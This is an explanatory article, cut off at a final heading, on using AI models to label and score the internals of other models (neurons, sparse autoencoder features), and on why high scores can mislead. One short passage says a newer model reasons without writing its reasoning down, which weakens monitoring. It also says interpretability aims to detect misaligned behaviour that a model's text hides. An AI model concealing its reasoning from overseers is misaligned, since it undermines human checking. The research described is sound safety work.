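# Using AI systems to interpret other AI systems: accuracy, exhaustiveness and legibility

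## What does it mean for one AI system to interpret another?

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain what happens inside other AI models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, computes its answers using billions of numbers set during training. Nobody wrote those numbers by hand, so developers cannot find the reason for an answer by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. Interpretability researchers try to work out the reason by studying the model's internals. They once did nearly all of this work themselves, but now hand much of it to a second model, which reads examples, runs tests or writes descriptions.

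The subject model is the model under study, and the explaining model produces the explanation. The explaining model may be smaller or larger than the subject model, or a copy of it. A "map" is any explanation the explaining model produces, from a list of labels to a paragraph of text.

### One sentence passing through a model

Anthropic's lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model arrives at this answer.

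The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, so that the numbers at "is" reflect "capital" and "Dallas" earlier in the sentence. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, using large collections of neurons. Finally, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, and "Austin" receives the highest probability.

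An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token. A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value per token, and researchers say that it "fires" when that value is far from zero. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation value times one fixed vector to the running state that passes from layer to layer. Because the vector is fixed, only the strength and sign of what the neuron adds can vary.

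Early studies suggested that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. On that view, the better unit of study is a feature, a direction in activation space (roughly, a pattern of values across many neurons) that stands for one concept, such as Texas or state capitals.

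To find features, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It receives an activation and has to reproduce it using only a few features from a large dictionary. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training rewards only successful reconstruction. A dictionary of unreadable features would score just as well. A person or a model has to supply the meanings afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which a feature is most active.

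Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features. They drew a graph of which features influenced which for the Dallas sentence, pruned it, and grouped related features by hand. Features for Dallas fed into features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" then fed into features that promote the output "Austin". These features form a circuit, which is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The model also used a shortcut in addition to this two-step route.

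The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a Texas step lies between the question and the answer, but much weaker evidence that the graph contains everything relevant. The stand-in rebuilds the original activations imperfectly, the leftover error has no interpretation, and the method takes the attention patterns as given. The researchers estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

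Researchers now dispute whether the intermediate step of finding features is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata began had counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. If the figure holds up, it changes which parts people should label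 but does little to reduce their number.

### Why people turned to automation

A person who spent one minute on each feature could examine 480 in an eight-hour day. At that pace, the 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from 2024, would take 62,500 working days, or about 250 years. Cammarata's neuron audits already extend to open models with trillions of parameters.

Circuits take even more work to interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

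An interpreter may be able to inspect only the parts of a model that matter for a given sentence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for this from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few chosen blocks of neurons and leaves the rest idle. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, but that still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 open models the same increase in error and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number of them. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

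The case for automation predates these counts. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gordon (2024) wrote that fully explaining models the size of GPT-4 would almost certainly be impossible without more automation. Gordon also noted the drawback that the explaining models are themselves black boxes. A developer who relies on one replaces the problem of trusting the subject model with the problem of trusting the explanation, which helps only if the explanation is easier to check.

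Meanwhile, demand for interpretation has risen. The easiest way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so human readers have less reasoning to check. Over the past year, Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its focus from its long-term project of decomposing models completely towards work with a near-term use in safety, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model's text does not reveal.

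### Three kinds of map

The simplest kind of map is a set of labels, each a short description of one neuron or feature, such as "Texas" or "names of state capitals". Typically, an explaining model receives passages in which the neuron or feature fired strongly and writes down what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts activations on other text. Labels can be reused because the same neuron is active in many prompts, but even a long list of them doesn't describe how the neurons and features work together.

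Functional accounts of circuits fill that gap. An account of the Dallas circuit might say that the model identifies the state that contains the city, then retrieves that state's capital. Researchers can use such an account to predict what will happen when somebody interferes with a step, and the Sacramento experiment tested one of these predictions. However, functional accounts take work to produce, and they may hold only locally, because Lindsey and colleagues built each graph around the attention patterns and leftover errors of a single prompt, and both differ for the next prompt.

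In a free-text reading, the explaining model describes a whole activation in sentences, without a list of parts. In a natural language autoencoder, one model writes a few short fragments about an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. For the activation at the final "is" of the Dallas sentence, a reading might be "a geography fact, Texas, the name of a capital comes next". Free-text readings are by far the easiest to read, but they are also the hardest to trace back to the activation, because the reader cannot see which numbers each phrase is based on. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to single out an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

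### Accuracy, exhaustiveness and legibility

Accuracy is how well an explanation matches what the subject model represents and computes. The research literature mostly calls this "faithfulness". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it should be a matter of degree. Any explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They think it more useful to ask whether an explanation is accurate enough for a particular task or range of inputs.

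An explanation is exhaustive, or complete, to the extent that it covers what matters in the subject model, which depends on the reader's purpose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants a list of changes that would get the loan approved, and every false entry on it does harm. The scientist can weed out false leads but loses a discovery if the explanation omits it. An auditor searching a model for a hidden goal is in much the same position as the scientist.

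Legibility is how easily the intended reader can understand an explanation and use it to predict or judge the model. Subhash and colleagues define a similar property, "compactness", by the mental effort an explanation requires. They acknowledge that the formulas in use mostly measure size, and they note that improving compactness often reduces faithfulness, and vice versa.

A map can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model with 200 neurons marks incoming emails as urgent.

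- One map consists of a single label: "neuron 17 fires on the word 'invoice'". It is correct and anyone can read it, but it leaves 199 neurons undescribed.
- Another map lists every weight and every multiplication in the model. It is accurate and nothing is missing, and no office manager could use it to work out which emails the model will mark.
- The last is one sentence: "the model marks emails from worried senders". It is perfectly clear and appears to cover the whole model. In fact the model counts exclamation marks and checks whether the email arrived after six in the evening.

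Worried people use a lot of exclamation marks, so the false sentence would predict the model's behaviour fairly well on ordinary mail. It would fail on a late birthday greeting, which might have many exclamation marks but express no worry.

### Plausible accounts, and causes

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its decision, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They argue that people can grade only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to grade faithfulness would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because the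 nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who trusts a plausible but false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

A model's description of its own computation can be clear and sensible but wrong. Anthropic found a harmless example in arithmetic. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, however, the researchers found one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately.

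Interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, yield plausible-looking explanations for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which the usual statistical analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans appeared to show regions that tracked social emotions. The paper calls for researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis, however plausible its label looks.

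A label can also be true but misunderstood. Most automated labels describe what activates a part, and a reader may take them for a description of what the part causes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when it activates and does not mention John, so a reader could see a mix of unrelated inputs and miss that the neuron has the same effect in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

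Cammarata had the same problem with a neuron for the *Titanic*. Many of its firings seemed unrelated to the ship, but the next word was often "boat", and the labelling tool had looked only at the text before that word. A label made this way is good enough for predicting when a part will fire, but someone who plans to switch the part off needs to know what the model will then stop doing. The surest way to find out is still to change the part and watch the output, as in the Dallas experiment.

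## How does an AI label another model's parts, and how are the labels scored?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Researchers already had tools for describing units in image models when a team at OpenAI used GPT-4, then its most capable model, for the second and third steps. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a label for every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and then tested the labels. Most later labelling work is based on this procedure.

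The explaining model, GPT-4, was far larger than the subject model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the class notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

### Explain, simulate, score

The team first ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of text excerpts, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how strongly every neuron fired at every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the next steps for each neuron.

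1. GPT-4 received the five excerpts in which the neuron had fired most strongly, with a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. (The team set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest.) GPT-4 then wrote a short label for whatever seemed to make the neuron fire.
2. In a separate run, GPT-4 acted as a simulator. It received the label and some new excerpts without any numbers, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
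3. A program calculated the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. This correlation is the label's simulation score.

The simulator never sees the neuron's real activations, so it should do well only if the label contains useful information about them. However, GPT-4 might write labels that helped another copy of GPT-4 in ways people could not follow. To check for this, the team asked people to compare labels, and people tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

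The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Most neurons fire rarely, so five random excerpts may contain almost no activity. The team also used a "top-and-random" set, which adds five excerpts where the neuron fired strongly. This makes the score less noisy but favours labels that describe only a neuron's strongest firing.

Correlation was a substitute for a more demanding test called ablation scoring. In that test, researchers run the subject model again with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

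$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with the simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

The "change" is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A score of 1 means that the simulated values leave the model's output unchanged, and a score of 0 means that they preserve it no better than the neuron's average value would. This test comes closer to measuring whether a label captures what the neuron contributes, but it takes a lot of computation. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked it reasonably well and mostly used correlation.

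### The arithmetic of a simulation score

For real activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar p$, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

The score equals 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and is around 0 when the two are unrelated.

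Suppose a neuron fires on names of fruit, and the test text is "The ripe mango and lemon fell", with one token per word. The real activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0). The explaining model's examples happened to include many mangoes, so it wrote the label "ripe mangoes". From that label, the simulator predicts (0, 2, 10, 0, 0, 0).

The means are 2.33 and 2. The numerator is 52. The two sums of squares are 67.3 and 80, and the denominator is the square root of their product, 73.4, so the score is 52 / 73.4, or about 0.71. That is a good score by the standards of this literature, although the label misses one of the two tokens on which the neuron fires. The large, correct prediction for "mango" outweighs the error on "lemon".

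The better label "fruit" might lead the simulator to predict (0, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0), which scores about 0.985. The predicted strengths are wrong, but this lowers the score only slightly because correlation ignores overall scale. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in the neuron's activity that the rescaled predictions account for. The "ripe mangoes" label accounts for about half of the variation. A label that scores 0.8 accounts for 64%, and one that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2%.

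### How well GPT-4 did on GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a reanalysis of their data, and scores fell in deeper layers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recalculates the figure for GPT-4's simulations of 400 sampled neurons and gets a similar result, 0.160. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

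These scores may be low because GPT-4 wrote poor labels. Labels written by people scored higher, which is some evidence for this. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. More capable explaining models did better too, though the gains were slow. Another possible cause is that many neurons have no short, correct description, in which case a better writer would not help much.

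One of the team's experiments suggests that scores depend heavily on what is being labeled. The team searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could describe well, alternating between writing a label and adjusting the direction to fit it. In one layer, these directions scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. The comparison favors the directions because the search selected them for high scores. Still, it helps explain why researchers soon moved the procedure from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which also correspond to directions.

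The results for larger subject models were discouraging. As Atkinson and Feucht put it, scores "plummet" as the subject model grows.

### Detection and fuzzing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) greatly increased the number of parts to label. Anthropic first applied the method to a dictionary of 4,096 SAE features, and its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used dictionaries of up to 34 million. Simulation is slow at that scale because the simulator has to produce a number for every token of every test excerpt.

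Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most of this effort is unnecessary. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity is between on and off. They therefore treat a label as a classifier that separates texts in which the feature fires from texts in which it does not.

In a detection test, the scoring model reads a label and a handful of short texts, and picks out the texts in which the feature should be active. It does not need to identify the words that activate the feature. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, described a feature that activates on idioms such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". Given the label "idioms", a scoring model should select a sentence containing either phrase and reject a sentence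 about train times.

Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right words. Every text in the test activates the feature and has some tokens marked. In some texts the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature, such as "over the moon", and in others they are other tokens. The scoring model judges which texts are marked correctly. A label that names the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two tests work best together.

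Both tests can use balanced accuracy as the score:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes answers}}{\text{all true cases}} + \frac{\text{correct no answers}}{\text{all false cases}}\right)$$

EleutherAI's detection test used 50 texts in which the feature fired, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts in which it did not. A scoring model that marked every text as active would get 50 of the 70 right, an ordinary accuracy of 71%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the active and inactive texts, would be 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A model that correctly classified 40 of the 50 active texts and 15 of the 20 inactive texts would have a balanced accuracy of (0.80 + 0.75) / 2, or 0.775.

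The two halves of the formula detect different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad and should produce false alarms, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and should miss the cases after "won't". But random texts rarely contain "stop", so a test has to include some near misses, such as "please stop", to detect that the first label is too broad.

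Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on price and on agreement with human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted particular texts. The prices below are for scoring 100,000 labels on 100 texts each, and assume that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B does the scoring, except in the last row, which uses a much smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers. Agreement is a rank correlation, where 1 means that the test and the human raters put the labels in the same order.

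| Test | The scoring model's task | Cost per 100,000 labels | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict a number for every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Say which texts activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Say which texts have correct marks | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar each text is to the label | $50 | 0.32 |

Simulation has two prices because there are two ways to run it. The cheaper method covers a whole text in a single pass, but it needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not release. In these figures, switching from simulation to detection or fuzzing loses little or no agreement with human judgement. The embedding test is cheap enough that it may be useful for a first sort, but its ratings are much further from people's.

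### Which examples the explaining model sees

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 only the excerpts in which a neuron fired most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces concise, specific labels that fit strong activations but miss many weaker ones. Sampling excerpts from the feature's whole range of activation strengths gives broader labels, which are sometimes too broad to be informative. On average, these labels scored higher in their tests, which also covered the whole range.

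The researchers' standard set-up gave the explaining model 40 texts of 32 tokens each. They expected it to miss features that depend on longer passages, such as one that might follow an argument over several pages, and left those for future work. Some features also fire too rarely to supply enough examples. In a run of 10 million tokens, 30% of the features in one large dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B fired fewer than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Much of this was because the researchers had cut the text into shorter passages than those used to train the dictionary. With passages of the training length, only 5% never fired.

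Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those written by Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored about as well as labels written by a person. They had not tuned their instructions for Claude, so its score may understate how well it can label.

### Training the explaining model

A numerical score can be used to train a model to write better labels. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 instructions and examples but did not train it for the task. Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned, or further trained, both the explaining model and the simulator. They wanted the explaining model to write descriptions of neurons that would let the simulator predict the neurons' activations accurately.

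A specialised model is useful because it does not have to work out the task afresh for each of several million parts. But it is trained to write labels that score well. If a simulator does well with the "ripe mangoes" label, training does little to make the explaining model look for the lemon.

### Labels based on what a feature does

The labels so far describe the text that makes a part fire. Some parts, like the neuron that promotes "John", are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues call such features output features. One in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that makes it fire has no simple description.

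The least compute-intensive way to label an output feature is to multiply its direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. EleutherAI tried this on a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that fired on a mixture of punctuation and words like prepositions and conjunctions. Llama, the model writing the labels, could not find a pattern in those inputs. When it was given the most strongly promoted tokens, which were "her", "she" and "herself", it revised its label to match.

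A more direct method is to turn the feature up while the subject model writes, then describe what changes in the text. Paulo and colleagues score such a label with a third model, which reads the altered text and estimates how probable the label is as a description of it. They subtract the same estimate for text that the subject model wrote normally:

$$S = \text{average } \log P(\text{label} \mid \text{altered text}) - \text{average } \log P(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})$$

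A high score means that intervening on the feature makes its label noticeably easier to guess from the model's output. Researchers need to compare features at the same strength of intervention, because the effect is easy to describe when a feature is turned up so far that the model only repeats one word.

In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test. The relationship was weak, but it suggests that some features that seem impossible to explain only lack a simple description of their inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) have also developed labels based on a feature's effect on the output. These labels may work better than input-based ones as models improve. A label that explains why a feature fires has to summarise all the computation behind it, which could be very complicated in a capable model, while the feature's effect may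 still be simple.

Detection and fuzzing cannot properly grade these labels. The label "promotes female pronouns" may be correct, but to use it in a detection test, the scoring model would have to work out where the subject model was about to produce such a pronoun.

### Common practice in 2026, and its cost

The basic procedure has changed little since 2023. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of SAE feature interpretability still use one language model to write labels and another to test them on new text. The paper studies four scores, which are simulation, detection, fuzzing and a newer one called purity. For purity, the scoring model rates how clearly each text expresses the labelled concept, and a program then checks whether the feature's strongest activations fall on texts that express it. A low score means that unrelated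 texts also activate the feature strongly.

Much of this work runs on shared tools. Paulo and colleagues released their tools as a library called delphi, and Neuronpedia, a public website where people can browse features and their labels, runs a version of delphi's predecessor. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses detection. Small, cheap models such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 now often write and grade the labels, whereas Bills and colleagues used the strongest model they had.

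Researchers are still changing the tests, partly because the scores have known flaws. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the scores vary more with the details of the procedure than with the type of autoencoder. Zhang and Wang replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking. The scoring model sees three texts, one each with low, medium and high activation, and has to rank them by activation. A random guess would be right one time in six. For the best dictionaries they tested, the model was right 79% of the time. They also limit the length of each label, so that the explaining model cannot do well by listing several unrelated triggers.

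In 2024 Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring the 1.5 million features of a set of GPT-2 dictionaries would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods. These prices are two years old, so they are more useful for comparing the cost of each step than for estimating what the work would cost today.

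At those rates, labelling the 30 million features from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $6,000, while labelling them by hand would take some 250 years. Checking the labels would cost much more, about $176,000 for detection on 100 texts per feature and about $5.6 million for the slower form of simulation. Researchers can save money by testing each label on fewer texts or scoring only a sample of the features. Some published labels have no score. One Neuronpedia entry for a neuron in GPT-2 small shows "No Scores" beside GPT-4 Turbo's label, which is a statement that there is not enough information to determine what the neuron does.

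## Does a high score show that a label is true?

A score measures how well a label predicted the activity of one part of a model, such as a neuron, on one set of texts. People who read the label usually assume that the neuron fires on the things the label names and on little else, or that the model uses the neuron to handle those things. High-scoring labels have done badly when researchers tested these broader claims. On some test sets, even a simple rule that doesn't use the label can get a high score.

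### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or both

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues took 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with scores of 0.8 or more, and tested them on new sentences. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and on nothing else. To find cases where the neuron failed to fire, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where the neuron fired on something else, they searched a large body of text for places where it fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

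On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score, the usual way to combine the two percentages, is 1 for a perfect label and averaged 0.56 for these. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the real labels did contain information, but they had many errors even though they were among the best 1% of OpenAI's labels.

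Among the 300, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). This may be partly because all of the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak.

Huang and colleagues show how a false label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's top-and-random test can reveal this mistake only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

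The test was strict in some ways. It counted any activation above zero as firing, although GPT-4 had written the labels from each neuron's strongest activations. Some labels were too vague to grade with confidence. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. The error rates are now mostly of historical interest, since they describe GPT-4's first attempts at labelling an old model, but the sampling problem is still relevant because it doesn't depend on which model writes the labels.

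*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies the scores themselves. One example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Share of the neuron's firings that the label covers | Share of the pictures covered by the label on which the neuron fires | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
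| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the neuron fires for pictures of pets. A researcher who looks only at pictures that make it fire cannot tell "pet" from "animal", because both labels fit all of them. Looking only at pictures that fit the label doesn't separate "pet" from "dog", because every picture of a dog also makes the neuron fire. Both wrong labels get a lower score on overlap, which is the number of pictures that fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

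Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for scoring measures. Both start with a correct label. One removes half of the cases it covers, and the other adds as many wrong cases as it already covers. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change. Of the 18 measures they tried, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap measure and the area under the precision-recall curve.

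Correlation passed only with random sampling. With that sampling, the correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the researchers made labels too broad. With a mixture of top-activating and random examples, like the one OpenAI used, it fell for only 60%. Ordinary correlation was also the best of the measures at identifying the right label for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. The problem therefore seems to be the choice of examples rather than the formula.

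Balanced accuracy, a common measure for detection and fuzzing, failed the test for labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand, and its label covers those texts plus an equal number of others. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, and its F1 score is 0.67. But the mistakes affect only 0.1% of the inactive texts, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. A small test with 20 random inactive texts has about a 2% chance of including any of the mistakes, so it is important to include near misses.

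### Labels without causal force

A neuron could fire on every year in a text even if the model doesn't use that neuron in its computations. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between prompts. In their illustration, the researcher records the neuron's activation while the model reads "The year after 2000 is", then substitutes that value when the model reads "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

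They ran swaps like this on groups of neurons, using tasks that involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, the neurons picked using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though those picked for numbers did better. When the researchers instead chose neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words, the swaps worked far more often on every task. So neurons with the right effect existed, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

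This result may reflect the limits of single neurons as much as flaws in the labels. Even the better method needed hundreds of neurons, and the team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's labels also described only what makes a neuron fire, not what its firing causes. But anyone who used them to choose which part of the model to edit would be relying on the causal claim, and this evidence suggests they might do as well by picking neurons at random.

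### The same neuron, searched in different texts

A label can also depend on where the explaining model's examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

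Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Two annotators also looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both saw one in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in activation space, although nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept.

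The researchers' explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close together and have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a search of another collection finds a different group of similar sentences.

This is a problem for automated labelling because the usual precaution, testing a label on new text, doesn't help if the new text comes from the same collection. The label "questions about the meaning of songs" could score very well on more questions from Quora. The study used whole-sentence activations from an older model rather than sparse autoencoder features, so its figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron is a poor guide to current dictionaries. Its advice to repeat the search on several collections still seems sensible, and is easy to follow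 when a model does the labelling.

### Scoring well without reading the label

Chen found a more basic problem in Neuronpedia's stored results for fuzzing, the test in which an AI scorer judges marked tokens. In 1,001 runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small, Chen compared the AI scorers with a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without using the label or the words. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, while the AI scorers averaged 0.838.

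The rule works because of how the software prepares the examples. It crops each active example to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token is the ninth in 91.3% of them. When the software marks an example correctly, it marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In inactive examples, it marks the same few positions every time, and the ninth is almost never among them.

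This result is weakened by a gap in the data. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version of it had produced the runs. If the marks on inactive examples were in random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and would no longer be clearly ahead of the AI scorers. The number of marks doesn't depend on this guess, though. Inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

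Newer runs on Google's Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the strongest token can appear anywhere. In these runs, the centre rule's score falls to 0.552, close to guessing. The counting rule still scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the AI scorers, but this comes from only 27 runs on 12 features.

These results don't show that the AI scorers used the shortcuts. The centre rule was wrong on only 16 items for each scorer that Chen checked, and the scorers mostly got those items right. But the scorers tended to be more accurate on features where the counting rule did well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks. Whether or not they used a shortcut, a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is hard to interpret as evidence about a label, because a rule can score higher without using the label.

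### Which excerpt, and which word?

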